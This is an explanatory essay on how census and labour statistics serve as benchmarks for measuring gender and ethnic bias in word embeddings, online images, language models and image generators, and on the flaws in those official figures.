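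Other jobs had a category in 1950 but lost it later. Midwives had their own until 1970, after which the Bureau combined them with other health workers. Garg and colleagues therefore had no 2015 figure for "midwife" and left it out of the regression, although it is the second-closest occupation to the words for women in the Google News vectors, after "nurse". Athletes have a match in the 1960 and 2000 lists but not in the three lists in between.

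### From categories to single words

Garg and colleagues matched the 1950 occupation categories to single words by hand. They mapped both chemical engineers and electrical engineers to "engineer", and they counted chemists twice, as "chemist" and as "scientist".

Researchers can merge categories in this way, but they can't separate workers whom the 1950 list combines. The list has one category for lawyers and judges, another for physicians and surgeons, and another for sheriffs and bailiffs. Garg and colleagues used all six words, as well as "doctor". Unless they found extra data, "lawyer" and "judge" have the same official share, and so do "physician", "surgeon" and probably "doctor". The 66 occupations in the Google News test therefore have fewer than 66 separate figures, and the p-values make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is.

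The invented figures below show what merging can hide.

| Category | Workers | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Other physicians | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% |
| Physicians and surgeons | 5,000 | 1,800 | 36% |

If news articles perfectly reflected the real share of women among surgeons, 20%, "surgeon" would have a score of about −0.054 on the line for Google News. But the official share for the census category is 36%, for which the line predicts −0.031. "Surgeon" would then be 0.022 closer to men than the census share predicts. This would look like a stereotype about surgeons, although the only error is in the category.

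A census category can combine jobs with different shares of women. Women were 82% of elementary and middle school teachers in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012). The share is higher in kindergartens and lower in secondary schools, but OCC1950 puts all these teachers in one category. The occupations in a category can also change between censuses. In 1980 and 1990, "professional nurses" includes health managers and physicians' assistants, while in 2000 it contains only registered nurses, so the category's share of women could rise between 1990 and 2000 even if the share among nurses stayed the same.

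A mismatch of this kind may explain why "sailor" was closer to women in the Google News embedding than census figures would suggest. The 1950 list has a category for "sailors and deck hands", but it counts people in the navy under the armed forces. News articles often use "sailor" for someone in the navy, and women are now much more common there than on merchant ships. If the official figure came from the first category, it excluded people in the navy.

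### Women's work that past censuses missed

Before 1940, the census recorded an occupation for anyone who was "gainfully employed". IPUMS USA calls this concept "amorphous" and notes that it was hard to apply to women, children and seasonal workers. From 1940, the census asked instead whether a person had worked for pay during a particular week.

Instructions to census takers could greatly change how many women were counted as workers. In 1910 the Census Bureau told them never to assume that a woman had no occupation, and to record wives who regularly worked outdoors on the family farm as farm labourers. That census counted about 1.8 million women in agriculture. In 1920 the Bureau made the instructions less insistent and moved the census from April to January, when farms have less work, and the count fell to about 1.1 million. Much of this fall probably came from the changes in procedure.

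In *Understanding the Gender Gap* (1990), the economic historian Claudia Goldin estimated how much work the 1890 census had missed. She added women who kept boarders, worked on family farms or did manufacturing work that the census had overlooked. Her corrections raised the share of married white women in the labour force from about 2.5% to about 12.5%, roughly the official figure for 1940. With the 1890 figure corrected, the fivefold increase in the official numbers between 1890 and 1940 almost disappears.

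The book vectors start in 1910, so Goldin's correction doesn't apply to them directly. But women continued to do the same kinds of work, and their official shares of some jobs may well be too low for the first few decades. "Farmer" is the clearest example on the list. On 100 farms where husband and wife do equal work, a census taker might record 100 men as farmers and give the wives no occupation, making the official share of women 0% instead of 50%. The share would still be 0% if the census taker followed the 1910 instructions, because the wives would be recorded as labourers and OCC1950 keeps unpaid family workers separate from farmers.

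Leaving women out of the census could strengthen its agreement with the text. Census takers and writers in 1910 lived in the same society, and many of them probably thought of a farmer as a man. If both overlooked farmers' wives, their shared assumption would raise the correlation. Jacobs and Wallach warn about this kind of false reassurance. A corrected census could count farm workers more accurately and still fit the embedding less well.

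The IPUMS data could mislead a researcher who studies women's work over a long period. For the censuses from 1860 to 1900, IPUMS USA does not count a woman recorded as a "housekeeper" as having an occupation if she was related to the head of the household. This is reasonable because she was probably a wife or daughter, but an author of the time may also have called her a housekeeper.

The census also records occupations for some people who are not currently working. In 1960 and 1970 the variable covers people who had worked at any time in the previous ten years, and from 1980 the previous five. Suppose a job has 40 women and 60 men as current workers, and another 20 women and 5 men have left it within ten years. Women make up 40% of current workers, but a researcher who forgets to exclude those who left would get 60 ÷ 125 = 48%.

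### Changing categories for race and Hispanic origin

The government has substantially changed how it measures race since the first census in 1790, as Mandapat (2025) notes in *Counting Race*. In 1930, census takers could record "Mexican" as a race. The Census Bureau dropped this category after protests, and in 1940 it counted most Mexican Americans as White. The Bureau first asked about Hispanic origin in 1970, on a form for about 5% of households, and asked everyone in 1980.

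Garg and colleagues use "White" and "Asian" only for people who are not Hispanic. For 2010 they could rely on people's own answers, but no census before 1970 asked whether people were Hispanic. For the older data, IPUMS infers Hispanic origin from details such as where people and their parents were born. A grandchild of Mexican immigrants could easily count as White under these rules.

The census classified people of Indian origin as White in 1970 and as Asian in 1980. The list of Asian surnames includes "Singh" and "Shah", and an engineer with either name could have moved from White to Asian between the two censuses without changing jobs. The group was still small, so the effect on the historical trend is probably small.

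Researchers who use labour statistics instead of IPUMS have a different problem, which is that the ethnic groups overlap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that Hispanic workers in its tables "may be of any race", so many of them also count as White. If a job has 100 workers, of whom 75 are White, 10 are Black and 20 of the White workers are Hispanic, the counts for the three groups add up to 105.

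| Who counts as White | White | Black | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who chose White | 75% | 10% | 65 |
| Only those who are not Hispanic | 55% | 10% | 45 |

Charlesworth and colleagues called an occupation "relatively more White" if the gap was above 50 points. This job would meet only the first definition.

### The 2024 standard and its status in late 2026

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the standard that federal agencies follow for data on race and ethnicity. Its *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the 1997 version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the new standard combines race and Hispanic origin in a single question and adds a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, who previously counted as White.

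The new category would change official shares even if nobody changed jobs. In an invented occupation with 20 Hispanic and 60 White workers, the difference that Garg and colleagues calculate is (20 − 60) ÷ 80, or −50 on their plots. If 6 of the White workers move to the new category, the difference becomes (20 − 54) ÷ 74, or about −46.

Agencies had until March 2029 to adopt the standard, and the budget office later extended the deadline to September 2029, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports. In 2024 the Census Bureau wrote in *What Updates to OMB's Race/Ethnicity Standards Mean for the Census Bureau* that its own research was consistent with many of the changes. In December 2025 Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, confirmed that officials were reviewing the revisions and might not use them, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). The Census Bureau delayed the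 changes in May 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

The dispute has since moved to whether the census should ask about race at all. In September 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed a rule to restrict such questions, arguing that the count "should be colorblind". *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026) reports that the plan would stop the census from asking about race and leave millions of residents out of the count. The question was still open on 1 November, when Contreras (2026) published *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*.

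The proposed rule concerns the questionnaires for the population count. Current figures on race and occupation come from the American Community Survey and the Current Population Survey, so researchers could probably keep comparing embeddings with those figures. But statisticians scale both surveys to population totals based on the census. Without a census question about race, statisticians would lose their main check on whether a survey includes enough people from each group. If the totals also left out many immigrants, the surveys might give too little weight to the jobs those immigrants do.

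### Who the 2020 census missed

After each census, the Bureau conducts a separate Post-Enumeration Survey and compares the two to estimate how many people the census missed or counted twice. The table shows the net error for several groups. A minus sign means the census counted too few people in that group.

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
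| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |
| American Indian, on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |

The 5% undercount of Hispanic Americans in 2020 affects a comparison with embeddings much less than it affects a city whose funding depends on its population. The 2020 census missed 4.99% of Hispanic people and overcounted White people by 1.64%. If these errors are the same in every occupation, a job recorded as having 20 Hispanic and 80 White workers would have corrected numbers of 20 ÷ 0.9501 = 21.1 and 80 ÷ 1.0164 = 78.7. This raises the Hispanic share from 20% to about 21%. Most other jobs would shift in the same direction, so the correlation between the recorded shares and the embeddings would barely change.

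The correction for undercounting would be larger for jobs that employ many people whom the census tends to miss, such as recent immigrants who move often. The published undercount rates are for groups in the whole population, so researchers can't use them to correct each job separately. A mismatched job category can easily cause a much larger error than a missed household.

### Limits of present-day surveys

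Figures for occupations with few workers are unreliable. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) lists 1,706 physicians and surgeons in its 2024 estimates for one part of the country, with a margin of error of 849, so the real number could be 900 or 2,500.

National estimates are more precise, but they are still unreliable for rare jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households, or roughly one in 2,200 American households. A month's sample would include only about 23 workers from an occupation of 50,000. If half of them were women, the 95% confidence interval for women's share of the occupation would run from about 30% to 70%. Annual averages are more precise, but they don't provide twelve times as much information, because the survey interviews the same households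 in several months. The Bureau generally withholds percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so researchers can't use its published tables to test an embedding on those occupations.

The survey also has no data for October 2025, because the federal government was shut down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics averaged the other eleven months and warns that the 2025 figures are not strictly comparable with those for other years. The gap hardly matters for most jobs. If the share of women in October had been two points higher than in the other months, including October would have raised the annual average by less than 0.2 points.

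The Current Population Survey doesn't collect occupations for members of the armed forces, according to IPUMS CPS's *OCC1950*, so a researcher can't use it to check the embedding of "soldier". Cleaners and childminders whose employers pay them in cash may not report the work. People who cook, clean and care for relatives at home have no occupation in the statistics unless they also have a job. The word "cook" covers both a restaurant worker and someone who makes dinner for the family, but official figures for cooks include only the first.

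Official figures also sort workers into two sexes. Garg and colleagues note that sex and gender differ and that some people are neither women nor men, but they limit their analysis to women and men "due to technical limitations". Even if they had used a list of group words for nonbinary people, they would have had no official occupational shares for comparison.

Finally, the figures cover only the United States, while English text comes from many countries. Women were 34% of American physicians and surgeons in 2011 but are a clear majority of doctors in Estonia and Latvia, so text about other countries can weaken the match between embeddings and American statistics for gender as well as for ethnic groups. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their book collection may include some non-American sources, but report that this does not appreciably affect the results.

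### How much could better counting help?

Researchers could fix many of these faults. They could divide archivists between two categories in proportion instead of assigning all of them to the larger one. For recent decades, they could use OCC1990, a similar variable based on the longer 1990 list, or leave out words with no good match. They could also replace early farm figures with corrected estimates and compare American text only with American workers.

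A simple calculation shows how much such repairs might improve the fit. If the errors in the official figures are random, then:

corrected r² = observed r² ÷ (correlation between official and real shares)²

The observed r² in Google News was 0.499.

| Correlation between official and real shares | Corrected r² |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 |

If the official figures have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, replacing them with perfect figures would raise r² only from 0.50 to 0.55. If the correlation is 0.80, r² would rise much more, but more than a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained. The real improvement could be smaller because the errors are not entirely random, as the example of farmers' wives shows.

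The gap between an embedding and the census includes noise in the embedding and the habits of writers, but it can also include people's associations, which no census measures. Suppose two towns each have 50 nurses, five of them men. In one town people regard nursing as an ordinary job for a man, and in the other they joke about it. A perfect census would report 90% women in both. A researcher would have to ask the residents or read what they write to find the difference. Ratings of stereotypes can also capture this difference, which may be why they added so much to the census figures in the test of 44 jobs.

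Word embeddings can still associate an occupation with a gender after the census drops its category. The Census Bureau stopped listing blacksmiths as a separate occupation after 1970, so OCC1950 has no figure for them in 2015. In the Google News vectors, "blacksmith" is still among the four occupations closest to the words for men.

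## Official shares as a standard for online images and generative models

Garg and colleagues compared their embedding with the census to find out whether they could trust the embedding. Researchers who study pictures and AI-generated text usually trust their measurement, which often only requires them to count women and men, and use official shares to judge the pictures or text. They therefore treat a gap as evidence of a problem with the material rather than with the method.

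A count of people in images is in the same units as the census, unlike an embedding score. If 30 of 100 pictures of surgeons show a woman, a researcher can compare that 30% directly with the official share of surgeons who are women.

### Google Images, Google News and the census

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures, text, public opinion and official statistics. The researchers took 3,495 English words for kinds of people, from "doctor" to "neighbour", and downloaded the top 100 Google pictures for each. Three raters judged the gender of every face. For text, the researchers used the same Google News vectors as Garg and colleagues. For public opinion, they asked 2,500 people which gender they most expected for each word. Official figures for 2019 were available for 685 occupations.

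All four measures run from −1 (women) to 1 (men). The table gives the averages for the 685 occupations.

| Source | Average | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Google News text | 0.00 | not a head count |
| Official figures | 0.08 | 54% |
| Google Images | 0.15 | 57.5% |

The pictures lean further towards men than the workforce does. Chance can't explain the difference, but it is only 3.5 percentage points on average. These averages weight every occupation equally, however few people work in it.

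The figure for text is harder to interpret. Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled the embedding scores so that the most female word in the list got −1 and the most male word got 1. If the raw scores ran from −0.30 for "aunt" to 0.20 for "uncle", a word with a raw score of 0 would be three fifths of the way along the range and would end up at 0.2, on the men's side. The zero point therefore depends on two extreme words, and an average of 0 doesn't mean that the news mentions women and men equally often in these jobs.

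The same difficulty affects the study's main claim, that gender bias is stronger in images than in text. The researchers report that other ways of rescaling gave the same result, which is reassuring, but no rescaling can convert a similarity between words into a count of people. Comparing images with official figures avoids this problem.

The pictures were close to public opinion. Across the 2,986 words that had vectors, they leaned towards men by 0.14 on average, 0.025 more than people's expectations did. The gap between the pictures and official figures was larger, though it covers a different list of words.

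The researchers also ran an experiment, which 423 people completed. Some searched Google Images for occupations, some searched Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. All then rated which gender they associated with each occupation. The image group's ratings were 0.06 further from neutral than the control group's, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the news group's barely differed from the control group's. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.32 after a text search and −0.62 after an image search. Pictures can evidently strengthen an association, though the average effect of one session was small.

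### The ages of women and men

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) used the same Google pictures to study age. Raters judged women to be younger than men in pictures from Google and Wikipedia. Women were also younger in photographs of celebrities whose real ages were known, by 6.5 years on the film site IMDb, so the age gap was not only the raters' impression.

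Governments record age as a number, but there were no official ages for women and men separately in each occupation. To compare ages with official statistics, the researchers had to assign 867 occupations to five broad industries and use median ages for those industries from 2019 to 2023.

In the official figures, women were older than men in sales, services and production in every year, but in Google Images men looked older in all five industries. This reversal is stronger evidence of distortion than a difference only in the size of the age gap would be.

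The ages in the pictures correlated with the official figures at 0.13, with a published 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.15. About 8,670 independent observations (867 occupations × 2 genders × 5 years) would give an interval that narrow. However, the official data contain only 50 different ages (5 industries × 2 genders × 5 years), so the real uncertainty must be much larger.

Industry averages can also hide differences within occupations, as this invented industry shows.

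| Job | Men | Average age of men | Women | Average age of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 20 | 37 |
| B | 20 | 45 | 80 | 42 |
| Both | 100 | 41 | 100 | 41 |

Women are three years younger than men in each job, but there is no age gap in the industry as a whole. Pictures showing women as three years younger in both jobs would be accurate, but they would still count as distorted in the comparison.

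This probably doesn't explain the whole result. In the example, the job with more women also has older workers, but across 594 real occupations in 2023, the share of women had almost no correlation with median age (−0.05). The evidence for a general distortion is therefore fairly good, but it isn't enough to work out how much the ages shown in pictures of surgeons, for example, differ from those of real surgeons.

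The same article also uses official figures to validate a model's associations, as Garg and colleagues did for their embedding. In GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, words that leaned towards men also leaned towards old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Guilbeault and colleagues report that these associations predict official ages, "affirming their empirical coherence". The two uses are compatible, because a source can rank jobs by age roughly correctly and still show the women in every job as too young.

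Their test of ChatGPT did not depend on official figures. It compared men's and women's names across the same jobs, so the researchers didn't have to decide which real-world figure the model should have matched. They asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, and varied the applicant's name. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model then scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women.

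### GPT-2 and the American workforce

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) were among the first to compare generated text with labour statistics. They studied the smallest version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model completed sentences such as "The woman works as a ..." 396,000 times, including versions that named an ethnic group or religion. Official figures for 2019 were available for 44 of the 50 most common jobs in its answers.

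The researchers used equal numbers of prompts for each combination of gender and ethnic group, so they reweighted the answers to match the real workforce. They then compared the share of women in each job with the official share. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of jobs, was 0.628, so about 81% of the pairs were in the same order in both lists.

The jobs were also less segregated by gender in GPT-2's output than they really are. Its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women were less than a quarter of the workforce, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they were more than three quarters.

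GPT-2's answers match the official data less closely on how women are spread across jobs than on the share of women in each job. It gave 11% of women the job of nurse, compared with about 4% in the official data. Its five most common jobs for women accounted for 41% of its women, while the five most common jobs for real women accounted for 17%. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. A model can therefore get the share of nurses who are women about right and still assign nursing to far too many women.

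The prompts specified the person's gender, so this test couldn't show which gender GPT-2 would choose by itself. Later researchers specified the job instead.

### More women in a familiar order

Chen and colleagues found that ten models ranked occupations more like human stereotype ratings than like labour statistics. They also compared the share of male characters with both standards. The last two columns of the table show how far the average share fell below each one.

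| Model | Rank correlation with labour statistics | Rank correlation with ratings | Men, relative to labour statistics | Men, relative to ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | −14 points | −19 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.70 | −20 points | −25 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −19 points | −24 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −18 points | −23 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 | −20 points | −25 points |

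Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men did in only 5. The models mostly ranked occupations in the stereotypical order but raised women's share in nearly all of them. Correlations reveal the stereotype and averages reveal the preference for women, so a researcher who used only one measure would miss the other pattern.

*Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* reports the pronouns used in stories by four models. In GPT-4's stories, 84% of doctors, 80% of surgeons and 98% of nurses were women. The near absence of male nurses fits the old stereotype, but the high share of women among doctors contradicts it.

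After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give helpful and acceptable answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra women come from this later training. Their evidence is that 82% of the main characters were men in stories by GPT-2 XL, which predates most training of this kind. But GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many other ways.

Gadhia and colleagues ran a better test in 2026 by comparing versions of one model, OLMo 3, that its developers published after each stage of training. Each version wrote short accounts of workers without being told their gender. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the original version after the first stage of additional training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the original version had made 60% of workers women (odds of 1.5), the last version would have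 made about 82% of them women (odds of 4.71).

Additional training therefore increased the share of women, but it is only part of the explanation. The original version already showed a higher share of women than the official figures in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked. The main results cover only 15 of these occupations, which the researchers chose partly by how the model treated them. The researchers included male-dominated jobs that the model gave to women but no female-dominated jobs that it gave to men, which makes the average mismatch look larger.

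### The most likely worker

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, compared 1.5 million invented American workers with official figures for 2023. Four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, wrote profiles for 41 occupations, with a separate request for each profile.

The researchers distinguish a shift from an exaggeration. Suppose women make up 20% of one occupation and 80% of another. A model that makes these shares 35% and 95% has shifted both towards women, whereas one that makes them 5% and 95% has exaggerated the difference. All four models exaggerated gender differences between occupations, and they usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender.

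Exaggeration of this kind can occur even when a model's stereotype is no stronger than the official figures. If 60% of the workers in an occupation are women, the best single guess is that a worker is a woman, and a model that makes the best guess every time will produce 100% women. Each profile is plausible on its own, but anyone who uses a thousand of them to represent the workforce will get its gender split wrong.

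The models' output also differed from the official figures on race and ethnicity. On average, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. Almost all the housekeepers in the output were Hispanic.

Overlapping categories probably explain part of the White shortfall. Many Hispanic workers also count as White in the official figures, so a model that calls them only "Hispanic" lowers the White share even if it describes the right people. Van der Linden and colleagues say the models gave people more than one label much less often than the official statistics do. If the models used fewer labels in total, that would also explain why the four average differences add up to −11 instead of about zero. Overlap explains less of the difference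 for Black workers, since relatively few Hispanic Americans identify as Black.

### Pictures with too few women

Several image generators show too few women, the opposite of the story writers' problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with American labour statistics, using 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations. On average, the share of women was 27 percentage points below the official figure in the oldest version, 28 and 31 points below in the next two, and 20 points below in the newest. Women make up 48% of scientists in the official figures but 1 to 18% of those in the pictures.

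Midjourney, another image generator, showed a similar pattern in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). It drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Official shares were available for eight of the 11, and women were the majority in seven of those. These choices mostly matched the statistics, but Midjourney drew women far too rarely to represent the workforce as a whole.

Image generators differ in how closely they match official shares. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorts occupations into five groups by their share of women in Finnish statistics. In occupations with 40 to 60% women, women made up 48% of the people drawn by Ideogram and 3% of those drawn by DALL·E 3. The share of women in Ideogram's pictures fell within the official range for all five groups. The study notes that some occupations would belong to a different group in another country, so a generator that matches Finnish statistics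 could fail to match those of other countries.

### Real, equal or expected proportions

Researchers who agree on the official figures may still disagree about whether a generator should match them. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares the share of men in generated pictures with the share among real American hospital leaders. The last two rows of the table are averages of the gaps for the four positions.

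| Share of men | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen | Real hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 100% | 96% | 68% | 73% |
| Finance chiefs | 100% | 84% | 42% | 65% |
| Medical chiefs | 100% | 91% | 53% | 86% |
| Nursing chiefs | 46% | 7% | 38% | 9% |
| Average distance from real shares | 28 points | 12 points | 22 points | |
| Average distance from 50% | 39 points | 41 points | 10 points | |

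Midjourney is the best of the three generators by the first standard and the worst by the second, so which generator is the most biased depends on the standard used.

Anyone can look up official shares, so researchers don't have to rely on their own idea of fairness. But van der Linden and colleagues call labour statistics "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal", and warn that reproducing them accurately can make existing inequality seem natural. They also cite research suggesting that people are less likely to consider a career if they don't see themselves represented in it. Kirk and colleagues leave open whether a model should reflect such inequality or correct for it.

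Equal numbers are a simpler standard, and researchers can use them where official figures don't exist. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) evaluates twelve models, including some from the GPT-5 family, by how similarly they distribute women and men across occupations. It also covers non-binary people, and GPT-5 mini placed 41% of them in information technology and software. Official figures cover only women and men, so they can't show whether 41% is too high. Equal numbers are less accurate, though, and someone who learned about nursing from balanced pictures would greatly overestimate how many nurses are men.

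A model can't meet both standards unless the workforce is balanced too. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, make the conflict precise. They ask a model which of two occupations suits a woman or a man, and let it decline to choose. Each occupation gets a score:

score = how often the model chooses it for a woman − how often it chooses it for a man

A balanced model scores 0 for every occupation. If a model follows the statistics, its score should rise linearly with the share of women, from −1 for an occupation with no women to 1 for an occupation with only women. An occupation with 90% women should then score 0.8, which counts as a large bias under the balanced standard.

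GPT-4o mini came close to the statistical standard, with a slope of 1.95, but its scores were 0.50 away from zero on average. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 was nearly balanced, with scores 0.07 away from zero on average, but its slope was −0.14. The slope, like a correlation, doesn't reflect a lean that all occupations share.

Ko and colleagues also asked 58 people to pick the least objectionable answers. The slope for their choices was 1.41, closer to the statistics than to balance. The participants picked "not sure" only about a quarter of the time.

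### What users prefer

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, ran a much larger study of preferences, with 719 participants representative of the United States in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated the share of women or men in six groups. Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people suffer from depression, disguised the purpose of the study. Each participant then saw eleven AI-generated pictures of ten people from one of the groups, ranging from no women to all women, and indicated which mix was appropriate.

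The table shows the answers for four of the groups. A "smaller majority" means that the participant wanted the larger gender to remain the majority, but by less than in their own estimate. (The study uses the word "kindergartner", but the estimates suggest that participants thought of teachers.)

| Preferred picture | CEO | Firefighter | Nurse | Kindergarten teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as own estimate | 18% | 32% | 26% | 30% |
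| Equal numbers | 5% | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| Smaller majority | 43% | 14% | 29% | 21% |
| Larger majority | 12% | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| Majority reversed | 16% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Left out of this analysis | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

Very few people wanted equal numbers. Results were similar for the other two groups, thieves and terrorists, so whether the group was admirable made little difference. Women and men answered alike, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. Overall, 14% of participants wanted all ten people to be of the more common gender, perhaps because they thought a picture should show a typical example.

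Richter and colleagues conclude that people want pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it. This is a reasonable summary, although only about a quarter of participants chose exactly the proportion they had estimated. Some may have forgotten their estimate, since they had answered fifteen such questions in steps of 10 percentage points. In a regression that controlled for the type of group, a 10-point increase in the estimate was associated with an increase of only 4.5 points in the preferred share. Random errors in the estimates would weaken this relationship, so the true one may be stronger.

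The word "real" in the title can also mislead, because the study compares preferences with participants' beliefs rather than official figures. Participants estimated that 76% of nurses were women, but on average they thought women should make up about 65% of the nurses in a picture. In the 2023 labour statistics, women were 88% of nurses. A generator that followed these preferences would show far too many male nurses by the official standard.

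For chief executives, it isn't clear which figure to use as the standard. Women run about 10% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, but they were 29% of all chief executives in the 2023 labour statistics. Participants' estimate of 20% falls between the two.

The study covers only gender and only American users. Richter and colleagues suggest that people might change their minds after thinking about the principles involved, and accept that a preference can't establish what is fair. Expectations may also depend on the pictures people have already seen. In the 2024 search experiment, a single session with Google Images strengthened associations. If developers match pictures to users' expectations, and those pictures then shape expectations, both could stay wrong.

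### Objections to a perfect match

A generator that showed the right share of women in every occupation could still depict them unfairly. For instance, it could make the women younger and less experienced than the men, as GPT-4o mini did in its résumés. Gadhia and colleagues found another such difference in OLMo 3. When they specified the worker's gender, additional training made the model's accounts of men much more varied in content, but had less effect on its accounts of women.

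Official shares are also a poor guide to individuals. If 95% of plumbers are men, a program that describes every plumber in a photograph as "he" will be right 95% of the time and wrong about every woman. The program should use the photograph, which is better evidence of a person's gender than the labour statistics.

Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) collected 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations, with equal numbers of women and men in each, for *VISOGENDER*, a test in which models choose between captions such as "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". A fair model is equally accurate for women and men, whatever their shares of the workforce. Most of the models were less accurate for one gender than the other, and they did little better than chance when a photograph showed a woman and a man together.

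This standard works because each photograph has a correct caption. Hall and colleagues also had models search the photographs using gender-neutral descriptions, such as "the doctor and their patient", and the models mostly ranked photographs of men higher. The researchers point out that this task has no correct ranking.
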